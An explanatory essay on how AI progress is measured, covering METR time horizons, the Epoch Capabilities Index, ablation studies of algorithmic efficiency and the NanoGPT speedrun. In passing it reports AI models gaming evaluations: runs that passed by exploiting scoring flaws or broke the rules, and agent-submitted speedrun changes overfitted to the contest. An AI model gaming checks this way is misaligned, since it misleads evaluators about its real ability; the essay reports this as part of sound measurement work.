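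One weakness of the comparison is that the same AI test score may not represent the same achievement over time, whereas a kilogram in orbit is the same achievement in 2025 as in 1960. Developers can train a model to do well on a particular kind of test without making it equally better at real work, so a cheap new model may be a worse product than an expensive old one with the same score. Ho thinks this should make people slightly more sceptical of fast progress, but not much, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

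### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Falling prices show how quickly a capability gets cheaper once a model has reached it, but not how quickly new capabilities arrive. To track new capabilities, Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the frontier has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

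That is 2.3 times as fast, but the speed-up may not extend to everything models do. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, and the three that showed it are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML V2, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, and progress on it did not accelerate. However, there was only about a year of earlier data, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

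Even the ratio of 2.3 assumes that every ECI point represents the same increase in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units in this way, as a thermometer does when each degree marks the same increase in temperature. Without equal units, he thinks, nobody can say how much better a new model is than earlier ones, or whether AI is improving exponentially. The index is still useful for ranking models and noticing when a trend changes.

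### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the research nonprofit METR, introduced the time horizon, which measures AI ability in a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR begins by paying skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools for running code, and staff check for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

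P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the same kind of curve as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a steepness of 0.7, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and on 20% of 32-hour tasks.

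The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

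Horizons have grown quickly, but the measured rate depends on the starting date and on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. Converted from doubling times, the results are:

| Models released since | Yearly factor, 170 tasks | Yearly factor, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 4.6× | 6.9× |
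| 2024 | 10× | 17× |

The estimated long-run rate barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023, but the estimated recent rates rose a lot. With the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better.

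*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most recent figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, or 10× a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, also estimated about 10× a year and predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

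### Too few long tasks

METR's set of tasks has not kept up with the models. The table combines its January estimates with two later ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
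| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not given |

The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its curve would cross 50% at a task length beyond most of the data, so one or two extra successes can move the horizon by many hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

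How METR treats cheating also matters more at this length. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports that one model's horizon was 11.3 hours if runs that broke the rules counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the updated results on November 20, including the figure for GPT-6 Astra. That figure suggests that forecasters were too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a work week. The trend since 2019 implied less than 20 hours.

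Errors in the human times affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is expected because an error that doubles the length of every task doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

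Doublings of the time horizon also do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fits a curve to the relationship between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

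Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, so some of the measured growth in those years came easily. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed. The increase from one hour for Sonnet 3.7 to a 40-hour work week in November 2026 is a factor of 40 in 21 months, or about 8× a year. This rate is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between.

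A time horizon is measured in hours, so its growth can be expressed as a yearly factor, unlike the ECI's, but that factor isn't comparable with one for dollars per kilogram. A buyer who pays half as much per kilogram can launch twice as much, whereas a model with twice the horizon doesn't do twice the work or have twice the value. The choice of scale can also easily change the apparent shape of progress. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year while horizons grow 10×, each point corresponds to a horizon about 18% longer, so the same models improve linearly on the ECI and exponentially in time horizon.

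### Software compared with other kinds of task

METR's main tasks suit AI unusually well because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons, but the horizons differed widely in length. It expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Models also did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

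The human times also come from people new to the task. An employee who already knows a company's code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that employee's work.

Models seem to lag most in judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

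Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. He compared the longest tasks that models complete there 80% of the time with the 80% horizons that METR's trend predicts for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models of September 2026, the trend implied 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

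The predicted horizons are less reliable than the internal data because Naam inferred them from ECI scores. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to his argument.

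This problem affects the level of the horizon more than its direction. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a rate. But if the difference lasts, the 10× a year rate applies to tasks that a computer can check, and progress on ordinary research work is considerably slower.

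## Experiments on where AI efficiency gains come from

Statistical estimates suggest that AI software efficiency improves several-fold each year, but they can't show which inventions caused the improvement. Researchers can test this directly with an ablation, in which they remove one component from a model or swap it for an older one, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it gets.

Researchers usually measure loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and shows how badly a model predicts text. They choose a target loss and count the operations each version of the model needs to reach it. If the full model needs 10¹⁵ operations and the version with the older component needs 1.87 × 10¹⁵, the newer component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.87×.

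### Small changes overlap

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain. (Hans Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*.)

They began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer compares each token directly with the tokens before it. Many earlier language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier ones. The table shows the gain from each newer component of the Transformer.

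| Newer component | Purpose | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes each unit's response to its input | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Marks each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| Cosine schedule | Sets the size of training steps over time | under 1.05× |
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Calculates how to adjust each parameter | 1.67× |

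None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted gain of 21.7 times for the modern Transformer over an LSTM, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. Four of the later changes together made an early-style Transformer 1.33 times as efficient, compared with a predicted 3.55 times.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading AI companies regularly find improvements of 1.2× or 2×. If those overlap too, multiplying them together would greatly overstate their combined effect.

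In an earlier experiment, reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) also found a modest gain of about 3.5× from three improvements combined, using a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, but could still explain a gain of only 76× in small models, far short of 22,000×.

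### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The loss of each design followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for early-style Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. A higher exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows. The two Transformer exponents are so close that Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between early and modern Transformers as equally useful at every scale. But the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widens with compute, so the gain from moving to Transformers depends on scale.

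To calculate this gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM needs. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or C^0.33, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.1. The fitted curves for early-style Transformers give these values:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
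|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 29× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130× |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

Ordinary algorithms can behave in the same way, like the one for finding the nearest point on a map.

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his coauthors recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow about equally, so the same increase in compute would make each about 3.2 times larger. The 2020 advice was nearly as good for small training runs but wasted more and more compute as runs grew.

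At 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Moving to Transformers contributed 352×, the Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate each one's share of the total from its logarithm. The move to Transformers accounts for 72%, and together with the Chinchilla rebalancing it accounts for 88%.

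The Chinchilla figure is less certain than the comparison between architectures. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's advice before 2022. For many models, nobody outside the company that developed them knows whether it did.

### Measured progress without new inventions

If the efficiency gain from an innovation grows with compute, software can seem to improve even when nobody has invented anything new. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, where C is training compute. The training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year, which alone multiplies that advantage by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year.

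Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas dense Transformers use all of them. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against dense Transformers.

Most statistical estimates don't allow for software gains that vary with scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed equal gains at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption. The right baseline for a forecast is a current model, because rapid progress relative to LSTMs doesn't imply any progress relative to today's best models.

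Small developers therefore gained much less from new algorithms than large developers did. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360× estimate depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, which stopped near 10¹⁸ operations. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷, about five orders of magnitude short of the models of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from 1.75× to 2.6× a year. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

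The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have done little of this work for LSTMs. Tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap.

The measured advantage of a new optimiser can depend heavily on tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) found that the best new optimisers' advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4× in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage stayed near 1.4× at similar sizes when the training settings were adjusted correctly for each size, and vanished when they weren't. Qiu, Chen and colleagues also point out that loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so a 2% difference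 in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2×. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that this gain grows with compute, reaching more than 7× at 10²² operations for a very sparse design. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token. It matched a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model while using less than a seventh of the compute. Such sparse designs mostly came after 2023, so this result doesn't directly correct the 3,360× estimate, but it is good evidence that scale-dependent gains continued after Chinchilla.

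The experiments also left out many techniques. In a forum exchange titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic lists more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. One of the researchers replied that the important later techniques, including reinforcement learning, fall outside the period from 2012 to 2023. That is a fair defence of the historical estimate, but it means the study doesn't measure how quickly post-training is improving.

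### Better data as the rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so they could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has produced much larger gains than better algorithms. His best example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Developers also pay experts to write examples of the skills they want their models to learn.

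Ho agrees that most of the gains probably came from better data, especially synthetic data and distillation. But he isn't sure this explains the size of the gains, because some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

Millidge admitted that his evidence was informal and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data. Newer data gave a 12× efficiency gain, and newer recipes gave 3.7×.

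Multiplying these figures gives 44×, but the newest recipe and newest data together gave only about 15×. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstated their combined effect.

This result is consistent with the finding that Transformers mattered most. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their experiment starts after the largest architectural change. Their result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile scored worse than models trained on GPT-2's older dataset, probably because much of the Pile is code, patents and scientific papers, which help little with questions about ordinary English text. The datasets might have ranked differently on a programming test.

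It is unclear how much of the data gain carries over to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a large public web archive, filtering may keep helping until training runs reach about 10³⁰ operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that current training runs use about 10²⁶ operations, roughly 10,000 times fewer.

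Data also mattered in a much larger experiment than Patel and Han's. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites results from Nvidia, which trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using about 5 × 10²² operations per model. Their average score on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset, a larger difference than the study found from the architectural change it was testing.

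Steven Byrnes tries to account for both kinds of progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He divides it into five parts:

- **Core learning algorithms:** the Transformer itself, then probably less than 10× in total since 2018.
- **Longer inputs:** methods that let models handle long texts, whose value he can't quantify.
- **Better use of hardware:** large savings at first, but with a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
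- **Data:** expert examples, filtering, synthetic text and distillation.
- **New abilities:** changes such as reasoning and image input, which efficiency doesn't measure well.

Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, data 8×, core algorithms 5× and better use of hardware 2.5×, though he says he has no experience training language models. These guesses illustrate how the cost can fall a lot without any single source improving very quickly.

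### Software progress at a fixed scale

The table converts these results to yearly factors.

| Change | Setting | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reconstructed changes except data | 1.3 × 10²² operations | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| The same changes | 10¹⁶ operations | 2012–2023 | 1.3× |
| Model recipe | 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.24× |
| Public data | 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.51× |
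| Recipe and data together | 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Nanochat, excluding cheaper hardware | GPT-2's performance | 2019–2026 | 1.9× |

All these rates are below Ho's best guess of 10× a year. They leave out most post-training and the private data that companies buy, so the true rate at leading companies is probably higher. Even so, public recipes and data together improved faster than both Moore's law and integer-programming solvers, which improved 1.22× a year. Without better data, recipes for small models improved about as fast as those solvers.

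Part of AI's apparent software progress therefore comes from growth in training compute. The models are no less capable as a result, but if spending slowed and training compute stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. Developers would then need new inventions or better data to keep improving efficiency.

The pace of future progress may depend on a few large changes, which are harder to forecast than a steady flow of small ones. Some large changes may also be hard to recognise in small experiments. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. Researchers tested it in 2019, mainly on small models, where it made little difference. It became valuable only when models grew large enough for memory to limit them.

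## Open-source development as evidence on tinkering

Leading AI companies keep most of their methods secret, so outsiders rarely see how they find improvements. Open-source projects publish their code and a record of every change. These records show how much people can improve an AI system by tinkering (trying variations and keeping what works) and roughly how much labour each gain takes.

### Why open fields might progress faster

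The statistician David Donoho thinks openness is the main reason machine learning has progressed so quickly. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that a field speeds up dramatically once its researchers share their data, share code that anyone can run immediately, and compete in public challenges, where everyone works on the same task with the same data and a leaderboard ranks their scores. A researcher who hears about a new result can rerun it within minutes, try a change and post a better score. Others then copy the change and try to beat it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

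He thinks progress is slower if any of these practices is missing. Teams in the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, shared a dataset and a leaderboard but mostly kept their code private, so they could not build directly on one another's methods. In clinical research, patient records are usually confidential, so different groups can't test their methods on the same data. This may partly explain why biomedicine progresses more slowly than machine learning, although sharing records would not fix the unreliable disease models that Scannell blames.

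Other sciences are also far from frictionless. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published research in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses gave the same results when rerun.

Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, agrees that these practices work and compares them to distributed optimisation, in which many computers search for a better solution to the same problem and regularly exchange what they have found. In machine learning, research groups take the place of the computers and use the leaderboard to choose which solution to start from next. Nobody needs to understand why a change helped as long as everyone can check that it did. Recht complains that few people study exactly why this works so well.

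If the analogy is right, tinkering can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be better, because it accepts only immediate improvements. This would be a serious limit in AI, where a few large changes such as the Transformer seem to account for most of the measured gains.

### Objections to Donoho's argument

Donoho's article appeared with 16 replies. In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, Gelman (2024) shares much of Donoho's enthusiasm but points out that researchers can be completely open and still do bad science. He has heard computer scientists complain that much of the work at top conferences can't be reproduced. He blames the pressure to announce a breakthrough in every paper, which tempts people to tune a method to one problem and leave out the details. He adds that open code conflicts with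 commercial aims and that competitions are narrow.

Critics of benchmark competitions worry most about overfitting, in which researchers get better at a test without getting better at the skill it is supposed to measure. In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, Gelman quotes the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who found it hard to tell how much of machine learning's apparent success was overfitting. She had just seen evidence that models' guaranteed resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that the ranking of models can change with the choice of tasks. But competition on benchmarks has also produced useful systems. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt sets out the critics' case and tries to explain why benchmarks have worked anyway.

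A bigger problem for Donoho is that the fields he compares differ in many other ways. Machine learning also received enormous amounts of money and computing power during the decade he describes. In his own example of protein structure prediction, researchers have competed since 1994 and, he says, followed all three practices rigorously. Yet progress was gradual until DeepMind entered with far more computing power and methods from machine learning. Open competition may have been necessary for DeepMind's success, but it wasn't enough.

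He replies that challenges had produced large gains in speech and face recognition before deep learning. He therefore expects that another approach would have improved similarly if deep learning had never caught on, which is possible but can't be tested.

Donoho also underestimated what spending could achieve. He wrote in 2023 that training costs could not grow by another factor of 100 in the next decade, and that more computing alone was unlikely to bring the gains it had before. At the rate Epoch AI measures, 3.5× a year, costs would have grown about 40-fold in the three years since, and models have kept improving.

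### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually clean example of the kind of competition Donoho describes. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. The rules of the main contest fix three things:

- the hardware, which is eight NVIDIA H100 chips;
- the text, which comes from a public collection of web pages called FineWeb;
- the target, which is a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not seen, equivalent to a perplexity of about 27.

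Contestants may change almost anything else, including the model's design, the optimiser and the low-level code that runs on the chips. Keller Jordan's public repository for the contest, *modded-nanogpt*, contains the history of records and the code. Anyone with suitable chips can run the code with a few commands.

Training times vary slightly between machines and between runs, so contestants average many runs and compare their code with the previous record's code on the same machine. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the next contestant's machine the record code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record, which became 85.58 seconds.

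The NanoGPT speedrun began with code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. By March 2026, after 77 records, it was about 1 minute 26 seconds.

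| Period | Training time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to about 3 minutes | over 50× |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | about 3 to 1.43 minutes | 1.9× |
| Whole period | 45 to 1.43 minutes | 6.5× |

The first eight months are a poor guide to how quickly people invent things, because contestants were mostly adding techniques that others had already published. METR classified the records by the source of their ideas. Directly imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3 times faster, and the contestants' own inventions made it only another 1.6 times faster. Over 22 months, the inventions alone amount to a speedup of 1.29× a year, close to the rates for integer-programming solvers (1.22×) and published model recipes (1.24×).

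Most of the gains also came from fairly simple changes. METR attributes about 21 of the 31-fold total to changes it calls shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library, which cut one record by 30%. But it also found that about a third of the records set after January 2025, late in the contest, came from original ideas.

Since then, improvements have been small and surprisingly regular in size. No single record has cut the time by more than 8%, and the average percentage gain per record has stayed about the same. The timing of records has been less regular, with little progress for six months in 2025, probably because the pace depends on how many volunteers are working. The ten most productive of 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup.

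### The labour behind each 1%

In July 2026, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussion. This gave 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model's estimates were lower than the hours the contributors recalled.

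The contributors mostly described tinkering. One looked through the trained model for anomalies, rarely read papers, and deliberately tried what METR's notes call "weird ideas". The other read widely and looked for ideas with some theoretical support, but still spent much of the time adjusting settings. One record came from three days of trying about 30 ideas, most of which failed.

The records probably took more work than METR estimated. One contributor reported spending about 500 additional hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the 24-hour average for the six records. METR also left out the work of people who tried but never set a record, and of researchers whose papers the contestants used.

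METR was surprised that gains had not become more expensive. Economists often describe research with an equation such as

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

where A is efficiency and R is research effort. If β is above zero, each further 1% takes more effort than the last. The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies that β was close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also weak, because the AI model's estimates of hours agreed poorly with what the contributors remembered. The contributors said that better tools and intuition had helped them, but that good ideas had become harder to find.

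### Testing AI agents against the volunteers

METR used its estimate of human costs to test whether AI agents could do the same work. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve equal improvements. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement with its first $1,000 and then finds nothing more, while people would need $2,500 for the same improvement. The agent's expenditure horizon is then $2,500, and with a larger budget it would be better to pay people.

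METR started six models from the March 2026 record and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and model use. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

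The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes because they were too closely fitted to the contest, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss. Critics of benchmarks worry about this kind of overfitting. The maintainer also praised some ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

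The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would rise to $14,400 if a 1% gain cost people $10,000, and fall to $120 if it cost $1,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks its setup used chips inefficiently. These models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

Four of the first 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. But when Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents for novel ideas, the agents could not beat the starting record, and the company's staff intervened about 100 times across all its runs.

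Old records are less useful for testing agents because the answers are public. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asks agents to reproduce 19 past records, sometimes with hints. When METR started some runs from a record set in 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed applying later improvements it already knew. METR therefore started its main runs from a recent record and checked that the models could not name the improvements that followed.

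### Muon's path into large models

The speedrun's best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser that contestants introduced in the third record. Most of a Transformer's parameters are arranged in matrices, and any change that an optimiser proposes to a matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ gives the strength of the change in each direction. Usually a few directions are strong and the rest are weak. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which has equal strength in every direction, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, but a short series of matrix multiplications called a Newton–Schulz iteration gets close enough, and GPUs can do it quickly.

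The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai soon used Muon to train much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot credits the later Kimi K3 partly to an optimiser called "Moon Clip", which is probably MuonClip, its own version of Muon. Moonshot then trained K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, its current best model. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the new model has three trillion parameters. If "Moon Clip" is MuonClip, an idea from the speedrun now helps train models about 24,000 times larger than the one it was invented for.

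This is good evidence that volunteers can find something large companies want, but not that the gain is large. The experiments on new optimisers found an advantage over AdamW of only 1.1× to 1.4× in models of around a billion parameters, depending on how well the settings suited each size. Muon is also the speedrun's greatest success, and most of the contest's other tricks may never be used outside it.

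### Why the frontier is harder to tinker with

The speedrun suits tinkering because each attempt is cheap and quick. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a record-length run costs less than 60 cents, and contestants know within minutes whether their change helped. The two contributors METR interviewed had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing in total, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

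A leading company can't test a change to its largest model this way. Eight H100 chips can perform at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations in 86 seconds. Forethought estimates that current training runs use 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 million times as many. Companies test most ideas on smaller models first, but the results may not carry over to large ones, as with multi-query attention. Even when many people have good ideas, the number of large experiments a company can afford may limit its progress.

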